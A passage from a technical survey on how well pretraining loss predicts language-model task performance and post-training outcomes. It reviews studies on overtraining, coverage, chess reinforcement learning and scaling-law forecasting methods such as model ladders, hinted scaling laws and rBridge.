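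The clearest counterexamples come from tasks that the loss-to-loss study didn't include: factual questions without answer options, mathematics problems with written solutions, and recall from earlier in a text. Mamba is particularly weak at recall. It matched the Based architecture in perplexity but scored well below it on recall-heavy tasks. None of the nine multiple-choice benchmarks requires searching a long passage, so Mamba and Llama could score similarly on all of them and still differ in recall.

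The range of losses a study covers may also matter. Mayilvahanan's team trained its own models on at most about 8 billion tokens, though it added public models with up to 20 billion parameters. Nakamura's team trained on 125 billion tokens, and the task loss on mathematics began to rise only after training loss fell below a certain level. A study that stopped above that level would have found that the two losses fell together.

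The loss-to-loss curves could also hide differences large enough to affect scores. The average gap of 0.01 bits per byte between architectures is about 0.024 nats per token at the GPT-2 tokenizer's rate of 0.293 tokens per byte. Over a 20-token answer, this adds up to 0.47 nats, which makes the answer 1.6 times more or less likely. The main curves also average over tasks, so an improvement on one task can cancel a decline on another.

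Most of the conflict is therefore about how far to generalise. When the data are fixed, it is reasonable to treat models with equal loss as about equally able on short commonsense questions. Nine such benchmarks can't support the broader claim that architecture hardly matters, because architecture can change how much a model stores relative to how much it computes.

### Choosing a design by loss

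Lourie and colleagues use the term "perplexity–capability correspondence" for the approximation that models with equal loss have equal abilities, and they base a method for designing models on it. If this correspondence holds, the design that reaches each loss with the least compute is the best choice for every task, including tasks whose scores nobody can forecast. Small experiments could then settle design questions without benchmark scores.

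The comparison is fair only if each design has good hyperparameters. Otherwise, a difference in loss may just mean that one design was easier to tune. The 256 configurations that the team needed at each size seem like a lot, but the number follows from how random search works. Near the best settings, the loss rises with the square of the distance from them. If γ hyperparameters really matter, the closest of M random configurations lies at a distance of roughly M^(−1/γ), so its excess loss is proportional to

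M^(−2/γ)

Trying 256 configurations instead of 4 cuts the excess loss by a factor of 16 if three hyperparameters matter, and by a factor of about 4,000 if only one does. The team estimated that the number that matter, γ, falls to about one as models grow, so larger models need much less searching. A law was visible without the other refinements, but they made it more precise, especially lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, which cut the squared error on the largest test model by 98%.

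The case study applies the method to the placement of normalization layers. The original 2017 transformer put these layers after each block, which made training delicate. Researchers moved them in front of the blocks in 2018 but did not agree that this was better until about 2020. Lourie's team sampled 128 configurations of the newer design at each of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, and 511, 512 and 128 configurations of the older design at the same sizes, respectively. By their figures for relative compute, all these runs together took about as much as five runs at one billion parameters.

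Before comparing the scaling laws, the team checked the assumptions behind them. The best losses from the random search followed the pattern expected near an optimum, although for the older design this held only for the very best configurations. As models grew, good configurations became much more common with the newer design but only slightly more common with the older one, and many of the older design's runs still ended at a distinctly worse loss. The common trend on ARC-Easy and similar tasks suggested that the correspondence between loss and task performance held.

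Extrapolation couldn't settle the comparison, because scaling laws with a shared irreducible loss predicted the losses of the 134-million-parameter models about as well as laws with separate ones. The team still favours the newer design, partly because a theoretically better design is of little use if developers can't find good settings for it.

Models with the same loss probably have similar abilities when they differ only in where a normalization layer is placed. Moving the layer changes neither the number of parameters nor the compute per token, so there is no obvious reason why it would favour knowledge over reasoning. This argument doesn't apply to adding experts, looping layers or replacing attention. A developer comparing those designs would need to test them on tasks where they are likely to differ, such as long recall or multi-step mathematics, which ARC-Easy doesn't test.

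Lourie and colleagues exclude choices of training data from their method because loss no longer tracks ability when the data changes, and they don't consider forecasts of task scores reliable enough to use instead of loss. For example, the two Mamba models trained on the Pile and C4 have the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, but one is clearly better on HellaSwag and PIQA and the other on ARC-Easy.

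## Does pretraining loss predict performance after post-training?

Researchers who compare designs by pretraining loss are judging base models, which have not yet been post-trained. Forecasts from this loss are useful to developers only if better base models are still better after post-training.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. The Chinese columnist 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reports figures from Anthropic for three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their pretraining losses are all between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. The figures came up in a policy dispute after OpenAI proposed a limit on pretraining loss to contain the risks of AI, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan objected that this would not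 prevent misalignment caused by reinforcement learning.

These models differ in their post-training, so comparing them doesn't show whether loss predicts performance when post-training is the same. Researchers have tested this by applying one post-training recipe to many base models.

### More pretraining can make fine-tuning worse

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining. They used Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations, and chose the best learning rate for each copy. Before fine-tuning, longer pretraining improved the results on every task. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion.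 Overall, it did about as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

In the team's explanation, fine-tuning changes the parameters and so damages some of what the model learned in pretraining, and the same change does more damage after longer pretraining. They call this increase in damage progressive sensitivity. It is closely related to the sharpness of a minimum, since both concern how much the loss rises when the parameters change.

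To isolate the effect, they pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of C4 and added random noise to the parameters. Noise of a given size raised perplexity more in models trained for longer. At first the benefit of extra pretraining outweighed this damage, but later the damage grew faster, so perplexity after the noise first fell and then rose. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same U-shape. Here the learning rate had fallen to zero by the end of every pretraining run, whereas the OLMo-1B copies came from different points in a single run and so also differed in their final learning rate.

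The paper derives the turning point for a simple two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives the noise another way to do harm. The net effect on the loss after noise is

change = 2dγ²σ − σ²

where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Only weak features are left late in training, so further training eventually makes the network worse after noise, even though it still improves the network before noise.

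A lower learning rate can reduce the damage, but the model then learns less from fine-tuning. When the learning rate was tuned for each new task, very long pretraining eventually worsened the 30-million-parameter model's perplexity on C4 after fine-tuning on four of the six datasets, including GSM8K and Python code. It worsened perplexity on the new task itself for only two datasets.

OLMo-1B showed the decline only beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter, which is 125 times the compute-optimal ratio of 20. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. If the ratio determines when the decline starts, which the experiments don't establish, it would start at about 17.5 trillion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model. This is close to the amount of data used in practice, since Llama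 3's 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

The kind of post-training matters too. Springer and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, but *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared it with supervised fine-tuning by training the same base model on mathematics with each method. Fine-tuning lowered the average score on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. A model that gets most of its post-training from reinforcement learning may therefore lose less performance on tasks it isn't being trained for.

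Two other studies of saved copies suggest that the harm is uneven:

- *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH. With longer pretraining, loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations kept falling, but loss on a different set of chats levelled off or rose slightly. The practical cost was small, because fine-tuned copies from late in pretraining won nearly half of their comparisons with the fine-tuned final copy.
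- *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compared copies saved at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens. After post-training on mathematics, the earlier copy scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one 29.8%. The researchers picked the earlier copy because it had done well on their own small tests of generalisation, so it may not be typical. GPQA is also small. With the 198 questions of its widely used Diamond subset, a gap of 6.5 points would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

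A similar decline has appeared outside language. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) pretrained models on EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain, by having them predict codes for hidden parts of the signal. Accuracy after fine-tuning could decline during a pretraining run even while pretraining loss was falling. For a model with 46 million parameters, average accuracy on 23 tasks was 59.05% at the best checkpoint tested but 57.07% at the last one. This difference exaggerates the drop because the best checkpoint was chosen by its accuracy. But that checkpoint also beat the last one when the researchers left the model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output, a result they had not used to choose the checkpoint.

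The EEG study also compared 26 pretrained models using both full fine-tuning and a linear classifier. In 80 of the 325 possible pairs, the model that did better with one method did worse with the other. No single pretraining metric, including loss, could correctly rank the two models in any of those 80 pairs for both methods.

### Choosing between base models of the same size

Developers often have to choose between base models that differ in data or training method rather than size. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each, varying the training objective, the mix of sources, and the filtering or labelling of documents. They fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task, then checked in how many of the 1,225 pairs a measurement taken before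 fine-tuning picked the better model, compared with the half expected from guessing.

| Measurement before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Perplexity on hidden spans of text | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Score on retrieval questions, with five examples in the prompt | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |

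Perplexity did worse than guessing, so a developer who always chose the model with the higher perplexity would have been right 62% to 67% of the time. Noise can't produce such a consistent reversal. The likely cause is the training objective, because some variants learned to fill in hidden spans instead of only predicting the next token. That training probably made their next-token predictions worse but helped them after fine-tuning. The result is strong evidence against using perplexity to compare models trained with different objectives, but weaker evidence against using it when all the models learn by next-token prediction, which is the usual case.

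A classifier that combined five measurements picked the better model in 73% to 75% of pairs. Zeng and colleagues consider the error rate too high for general use, though the method was more reliable when the two models differed clearly.

*Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) pretrained models on different mixes of languages, fine-tuned them to translate and measured BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. BLEU improved predictably with more pretraining data when that data suited the language pair, but fluctuated when it did not. For translation from English to French, BLEU improved predictably when the pretraining data was entirely French, but not when it contained no French.

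In this study, even task loss after fine-tuning did not always predict BLEU. The two agreed for English to German across all the pretraining mixes, but could diverge elsewhere. Some of the mismatch between pretraining loss and BLEU therefore came from how BLEU scores translations, and would have appeared even if loss after fine-tuning had tracked pretraining loss perfectly.

Benchmark scores from before post-training can also mislead. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on the development of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, compares 23 checkpoints before and after light fine-tuning. The developers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 6.3 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instructions, making two passes over the data for the 13 earlier checkpoints and one pass for the 10 later ones. The rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.80 in the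 earlier group and 0.44 in the later one. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion training tokens, the average benchmark score after fine-tuning rose from 65.3% to 66.8%, while the base model's average stayed around 61%, making training appear to have stalled.

This comparison measures benchmark scores before fine-tuning, not loss. In the published results, checkpoints from later in the run nearly always did better after fine-tuning, and ranking them by number of training steps gives a correlation of 0.96 with the fine-tuned scores in both groups. If loss fell steadily through each stage, as it usually does, it would have ranked the checkpoints better than the benchmarks did. The developers fine-tuned each checkpoint with only one random seed and used different benchmarks before and after fine-tuning, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints mean little.

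Models that score alike after fine-tuning can also diverge with further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six versions of a partly trained model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, at most 1% of the total. After identical fine-tuning, the six scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. They then diverged widely under the same further training, whether by reinforcement learning or a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Average loss over the whole corpus would barely reflect such a small change in the data.

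### The mean and the tail

Reinforcement learning needs something to reward. In a common method, GRPO, the model samples a group of g answers to each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, or every answer is right, the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of p, the average variance of the rewards within a group is

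p × (1 − p) × (g − 1)/g

For groups of eight, this is 0.219 at a success rate of 50% but only 0.009 at 1%, where all eight answers are wrong 92% of the time. Aphale and Liu used this formula in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* to explain why the best-scoring fine-tuned checkpoint can be the worst starting point for reinforcement learning. When they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model for longer, its answers became less varied, and the best pass@10 it reached during reinforcement learning fell from 0.806 to 0.481.

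The useful question about a base model is therefore how often it produces a good answer within a reasonable number of attempts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of this. Let P(y|x) be the probability of answer y to prompt x in the training distribution, and Q(y|x) the probability the model gives it. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = Pr[P(y|x)/Q(y|x) ≥ N]

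for prompts and answers drawn from the training distribution. It is the share of those answers that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, so lower is better. If the training distribution gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the model gives it 0.0001, the ratio is 5,000. The answer counts as a failure for N = 1,000 but not for N = 10,000.

Loss and coverage both depend on the ratio P/Q. The average of log(P/Q) over whole answers is the KL divergence, which is the reducible loss per answer rather than per token. Coverage depends on how often log(P/Q) exceeds log N.

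Suppose each prompt has one correct answer, which always follows it in the training distribution. Model A assigns every correct answer a probability of e^−5, or about 0.0067. Model B assigns the correct answer a probability of 1 on 90% of prompts and e^−50 on the other 10%. Both have a KL divergence of 5 nats. The table shows how often each finds the correct answer.

| Samples per prompt | Model A | Model B |
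|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 90% |
| 100 | 49% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 90% |

Model B has the same loss as Model A, but it performs far better with one attempt and worse with 1,000. Reinforcement learning also can't fix B's remaining failures, because B will almost never sample an answer that can be rewarded.

A low loss does guarantee some coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that for N of at least e,

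Cov_N ≤ KL/log(N/e)

The proof uses the ratio r = P/Q. The quantity log r + 1/r − 1 is never negative, and its average under P is at most the KL divergence, because the average of 1/r under P is at most 1. When r is at least N, the quantity is at least log N − 1 = log(N/e). The share of answers with such a ratio therefore can't exceed KL/log(N/e).

The guarantee is weak. With a KL divergence of 5 nats and N = 1,000, it limits failures to 85% of answers. At 20 nats the limit is 339%, which is useless because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. A long answer of 2,000 tokens reaches 20 nats with an excess loss of only 0.01 nats per token.

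Coverage can be much better than the bound suggests. Suppose a correct answer takes an unusual form once in 10,000 cases, and a model that learns only from observed frequencies is trained on 1,000 examples. About nine times out of ten, the unusual form will not appear in those examples, and the model will give it a probability of zero. Its KL divergence is then infinite, but its coverage fails on only 0.01% of answers. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that next-token training can improve coverage faster than it improves loss, and that coverage avoids the dependence on answer length.

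They compared the two measures on a task that requires reasoning about graphs (networks of linked points). They knew the training distribution, so they could calculate both measures exactly. As training continued, KL divergence kept improving, but coverage could get worse. The two measures predicted about equally well whether at least one of N answers would be correct when N was small, but coverage was the better predictor when N was large. For large N, the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence was not the best one. In a second experiment, KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the length of the problems, while coverage stayed about the same.

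The theory has two main limits. Nobody can calculate coverage for ordinary text, because the true probabilities are unknown, so developers would have to estimate it indirectly. The proofs also cover only choosing the best of N samples, not reinforcement learning, for which Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* provides some empirical support. Among checkpoints from throughout pretraining, those with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally also had a higher pass@k afterwards.

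*Neural Thickets* (2026) applies a related idea to a model's parameters instead of its answers. It measures solution density, the share of random parameter changes that improve the model's score on a task. If the density is 1%, 500 random changes have a 99% chance of including at least one that helps. The researchers tried 1,000 random changes on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that density increased with model size. In current large models, it was high enough for guessing parameter changes at random to work as a post-training method.

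This is consistent with Springer's experiments, in which random noise hurt performance, because a typical change can make a model worse on average while a few changes help with one task. Changes that helped one task often hurt others. Larger models usually have both lower loss and higher density, so the result doesn't show whether density would distinguish two models with equal loss.

Averages are also of little use for predicting which individual problems post-training will fix. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined 18 post-training runs from two 1.5-billion-parameter models, using competition problems that the starting models rarely solved. Different runs from the same model mostly improved on the same problems, so there was a pattern to predict. The table shows how three measurements correlated with the improvement on each problem. The last row gives the highest correlation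 possible given the noise.

| Measurement | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate before the runs | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average log probability per token of a correct solution | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Total log probability of a correct solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Highest possible | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The total is a better guide than the average per token, which leaves out the most and least likely 5% of tokens. This fits the theory, because the chance of sampling a particular solution depends on its total probability. But even the best measurement or combination that Duan tried explained only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in improvement, while the same signals explained 54% and 58% of that in final accuracy. A model's final accuracy on a problem is easier to predict because it partly reflects the ability the model started with.

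### Chess as a favourable case

Shen and colleagues found that pretraining loss was a good predictor of performance after reinforcement learning. They pretrained models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of possible moves, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model received a reward only if it found every correct move in a puzzle. They ran reinforcement learning from 36 starting points, using models with 20 million to 680 million parameters saved at different stages of pretraining.

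Within the range they tested, the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute C spent on reinforcement learning:

R(C) = R_ref + B × log10(C/C_ref)

Pretraining loss was a good predictor of R_ref, the performance at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. The slope B, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, so loss alone doesn't determine the whole curve. If a large model and a smaller one trained on more tokens have the same loss, the smaller one should gain more from each increase in reinforcement learning compute.

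Before reinforcement learning, the best model sizes for loss and for puzzles were nearly the same. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 at every size, but for all except the smallest model, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and further pretraining often raised it more than reinforcement learning did. A developer who plans to sample many answers might therefore prefer to put more of the budget into pretraining.

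The single-domain corpus probably explains much of this success, because a model can't lower its loss by learning anything unrelated to chess. The models also differed only in size and length of training, and loss is most reliable for comparing models that differ in these ways. Post-training also resembled pretraining, since the lines of moves used for fine-tuning came from a pretrained chess model. Fine-tuning may therefore have required smaller changes to the parameters than teaching a web-trained model to hold conversations.

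Even in chess, loss is an imperfect measure of skill, because a model that predicts human games well must also predict human mistakes. Loss still predicted performance after post-training over the range tested, though the main results leave out the hardest group of puzzles, which the models rarely solved.

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with a one-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Longer pretraining again led to better performance after reinforcement learning and a steeper slope. This extends the finding from chess to language, but only for one subject and one model size. The longest run used 200 tokens per parameter, less than a tenth of the ratio at which OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune, so the two results are compatible.

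Developers of general models can't limit their whole corpus to one subject, but they can measure loss on a narrow set of tokens. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) does this for coding agents, which are models that fix software over many steps. It measures the loss of three base models on the decisive actions in recorded attempts, then fine-tunes all three in the same way. The base models' losses were 0.149, 0.100 and 0.092 bits per byte, and after fine-tuning, they solved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. Three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, so this comparison is encouraging but far from conclusive.

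## What predicts task performance better than average loss?

A developer who wants a better predictor of task performance than average loss can measure loss on the benchmark's own answers, predict scores directly from compute, make the benchmark easier for small models, or collect more detailed statistics on individual tokens. Researchers have tested these methods on different forecasting problems, so a lower error in one study doesn't necessarily mean a better method.

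### Two-stage prediction with task loss

A two-stage prediction can use task loss as its intermediate step instead of an average over a whole corpus. Meta did this to forecast the performance of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. As *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes, the team trained small models with between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and found the compute-optimal size at each budget. The forecast then took two steps:

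1. Fit a line relating the task loss of the compute-optimal models to their training compute, and extend it to the large model's budget of 3.8×10^25 FLOP.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve relating task loss to accuracy, and use it to convert the predicted loss into a score.

For the second step, the team added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute. These had a different data mix and tokenizer, so the forecast assumes that a given task loss corresponds to the same accuracy in both families. On ARC-Challenge, the forecast only slightly underestimated the final score, even though the large model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest budget in the first fit. Meta showed the result for only this benchmark and did not give a figure for the error.

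Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the approach on eight multiple-choice tasks with answer-text scoring. They built a "ladder" of 16 models by training each of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the compute-optimal amount of data. The targets were two OLMo 2 models trained on the same data mix, one with 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion tokens, the other with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two targets.

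The first step uses the familiar formula E + A/N^a + B/D^b, but for task loss in bits per byte. The second fits an S-shaped curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder. For MMLU, the two fitted formulas are

L(N, D) = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + exp(−4.83 × (L − 0.62)))

When the loss is very high, the second formula gives 26%, which is close to chance. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the formulas give a loss of about 0.75 and an accuracy of 51.5%. The model scored about 49%. The team's own forecast was off by only 0.6 points, so the larger error here is probably due to rounding in the published constants. Near this loss, an error of 0.01 bits per byte in the first step changes the MMLU forecast by about 0.8 points. On HellaSwag, where the curve is steeper, the same error can change the forecast by up to 2.3 points.

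The team repeated the forecasts with ordinary loss on C4 web text as the intermediate step. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Task | Task loss, 7B | Task loss, 13B | C4 loss, 7B | C4 loss, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
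| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Average | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Loss on generic web text (C4) had the lower average error for both target models, mainly because task loss did badly on the two ARC sets. Without those sets, the average error for the smaller model is 2.0 points with task loss and 2.4 with C4 loss, and for the larger model it is 2.0 and 3.9. Bhagia and colleagues recommend task loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and because C4 loss may not work for tasks unlike web text. The comparison also favours C4 loss because all the models shared a data mix and nearly the same architecture, and average loss is most reliable under those conditions.

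Accuracy depends on the wrong options too, so the team also tried a version of task loss that includes them. When its true value was known, this measure predicted accuracy somewhat better than ordinary task loss, with an average relative error of 2.75% against 3.6%. But the complete forecasts were worse, missing by about 5 points on average, because the measure varies little. On PIQA, which has two options per question, it is 0.69 for a model at chance and 0.65 for a model with 83% accuracy, so a tiny error in predicting the measure greatly changes the predicted accuracy.

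The same ladder also predicted a 32-billion-parameter model's scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa to within 3 points, though errors were larger overall. Option-letter scoring was harder to forecast because the ladder models scored at chance. To predict MMLU in that format, the team had to fit the curve to early checkpoints of the target models. These forecasts missed by 0.3 and 0.4 points, but they required about half of the 7-billion-parameter model's training run and a quarter of the larger model's.

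### Predicting scores directly from compute

In a two-stage forecast, the second step can magnify errors from the first. Krajewski and colleagues avoid this by leaving loss out. They first correct accuracy Q for guessing, then fit a power law to its negative logarithm:

Q′ = (Q − Q_chance)/(1 − Q_chance)

−ln Q′ = A/C^a

Here C is training compute, and A and a are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. If a is 0.2, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q′ by 0.63. Starting from a corrected accuracy of 8%, successive tenfold increases give 20%, 37%, 53%, 67% and 78%. The gains first grow and then shrink, producing the S-shaped curve that benchmark scores often follow.

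The study covers 130 training runs. For the main test, the team fitted the law to runs with up to 6×10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points over 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. On LBPP, a set of programming problems, the error was only 1.5 points, but this was 13% of the score because the models solved so few problems.

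On the same data, two-stage forecasts, which predict task loss from compute and then accuracy from task loss, were off by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average. The direct law was off by 1.5 points in that comparison, slightly less than in the main results.

Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite. Their forecasts became much worse when they merged their two steps into one formula. However, they estimated seven constants from 16 models that varied in both size and tokens per parameter, while Krajewski and colleagues estimated two constants from more runs, all at 20 tokens per parameter. Bhagia and colleagues also extrapolated much further, to models with about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest ladder model. The direct method's lower error therefore doesn't show that it would have predicted those models better.

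The direct law is of little use for tasks that small models can't yet do, because the fit leaves out runs near chance. It also assumes a fixed data mix. When the team trained on C4 alone, scores on general questions still followed the law, but performance on code and mathematics fell to chance. To let the ratio of tokens to parameters vary, the team replaced A/C^a with separate terms for parameters and tokens, A/N^a + B/D^b. This version's predictions were off by an average of 1.8 points on held-out runs, which had either more compute or more tokens per parameter than the runs in the fit.

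### Giving small models hints

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, address the near-zero scores that other methods discard. They make a benchmark easier by showing the model part of a correct solution, either the beginning or a random selection of words. A third method adds the output scores of a stronger "teacher" model to those of the model being tested. Small models begin to solve problems as the hints get stronger, and the researchers fit one formula to all the results:

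accuracy = max(floor, low + (high − low)/(1 + exp(−(u × log10 C + v × H + w))))

Here C is training compute, H is the hint level, and the other terms are fitted constants. Setting H to 0 gives a forecast for the original benchmark. The formula assumes that hints and compute trade off at a constant rate. If u is 1.5 and v is 6, raising H from 0 to 0.5 has the same effect as multiplying compute by 100.

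The team tested this on Delphi, a series of openly released models trained with 3×10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The largest scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The researchers predicted this score to within 3 points by applying the teacher method to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, whereas an ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, hints cut the median error from 21 to 4.3 points. For a model that scored 12% on AIME, a mathematics competition, an ordinary curve based on two small Qwen2.5 models predicted almost 100%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

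These results overstate the benefit for benchmarks in general, because the main comparisons leave out cases where every model in a family scored above zero, which ordinary curves handle better. The method also needs worked solutions. Training models with up to three random seeds at each compute budget, rather than using only the original runs, cut the average error of the Delphi forecasts from 10.2 points to 3.3.

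A related experiment shows that task loss can also fail to separate weak models. The team ranked seven models with nearly equal, near-zero scores on AIME, and seven more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. They compared each ranking with the true order using Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Ranking by loss on the reference solutions gave a τ of 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam. One attempt per problem with hints ranked the models better than loss did on both benchmarks, and about as well as five or six attempts without hints.

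### Learning from earlier training runs

The forecasting methods so far assume a particular shape of curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* instead trains a small neural network, NeuNeu, to learn the patterns from 144 earlier runs in *DataDecide*. To forecast a new run, NeuNeu uses three kinds of information:

- the model's task scores during the first 20% of training
- the amount of compute between measurements
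- the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of validation text

NeuNeu uses these to predict the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for a logistic law that converts average loss into accuracy. The logistic law used the true future loss, so its errors came only from that conversion. The test runs included larger models and an architecture absent from NeuNeu's training data.

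The average mostly reflects MMLU, because 57 of the 66 tasks are MMLU subjects. On MMLU, NeuNeu's error was 2.0 points and the logistic law's was 3.6, barely better than the 3.9 from always predicting the average score from past runs.

The researchers also trained versions of the network with less information. The table shows four benchmarks, with errors in percentage points.

| Predictor | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | BoolQ | MMLU |
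|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic law with true future loss | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| Network with past scores only | 0.9 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Network with past scores and average token probability | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| NeuNeu (past scores and individual token probabilities) | 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 2.0 |

The researchers attribute about 90% of the improvement to past scores and the flexible network, and 10% to the individual token probabilities. Adding the average probability, which stands in for average loss, made the forecast worse on eight of the ten benchmarks in the full table.

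This is weaker evidence against average loss than it looks. The network with average probabilities also averaged them over all the checkpoints so far, so its input didn't show whether the model had recently improved. A version with the whole sequence of average losses might have done better. Still, the results suggest that a developer who already has early task scores gains little from adding a single average.

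NeuNeu can help a developer decide which of two runs to continue. It picked the run with the better final score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law. It can't help choose a design before training starts, because it needs scores from the first fifth of the run. The study covers only tasks scored by multiple-choice accuracy, and these scores may change more smoothly than scores on problems where the model has to write out an answer.

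### Measuring how well a model follows an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still find each step of a good solution fairly probable. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, use this in a method called rBridge. They ask a frontier model to write out its reasoning for each problem, then calculate a small model's loss on that text. Each token's loss counts in proportion to the frontier model's own confidence in the token:

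weighted loss = −ln P_small(token) × weight

The weight is the frontier model's probability for the token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the small model gives two tokens a probability of 0.1 each, a token with a weight of 0.9 has a weighted loss of 2.07 and one with a weight of 0.2 has a weighted loss of 0.46. The weighting is meant to emphasise steps that matter for the solution over formatting and arbitrary word choices.

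The next table shows how well four measurements on a one-billion-parameter model predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model, with errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Small model's own score | Loss on the benchmark's answers | Loss on expert reasoning | rBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| MATH500 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.3 | 7.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
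| MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) | 1.6 | 12.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.0 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 3.7 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

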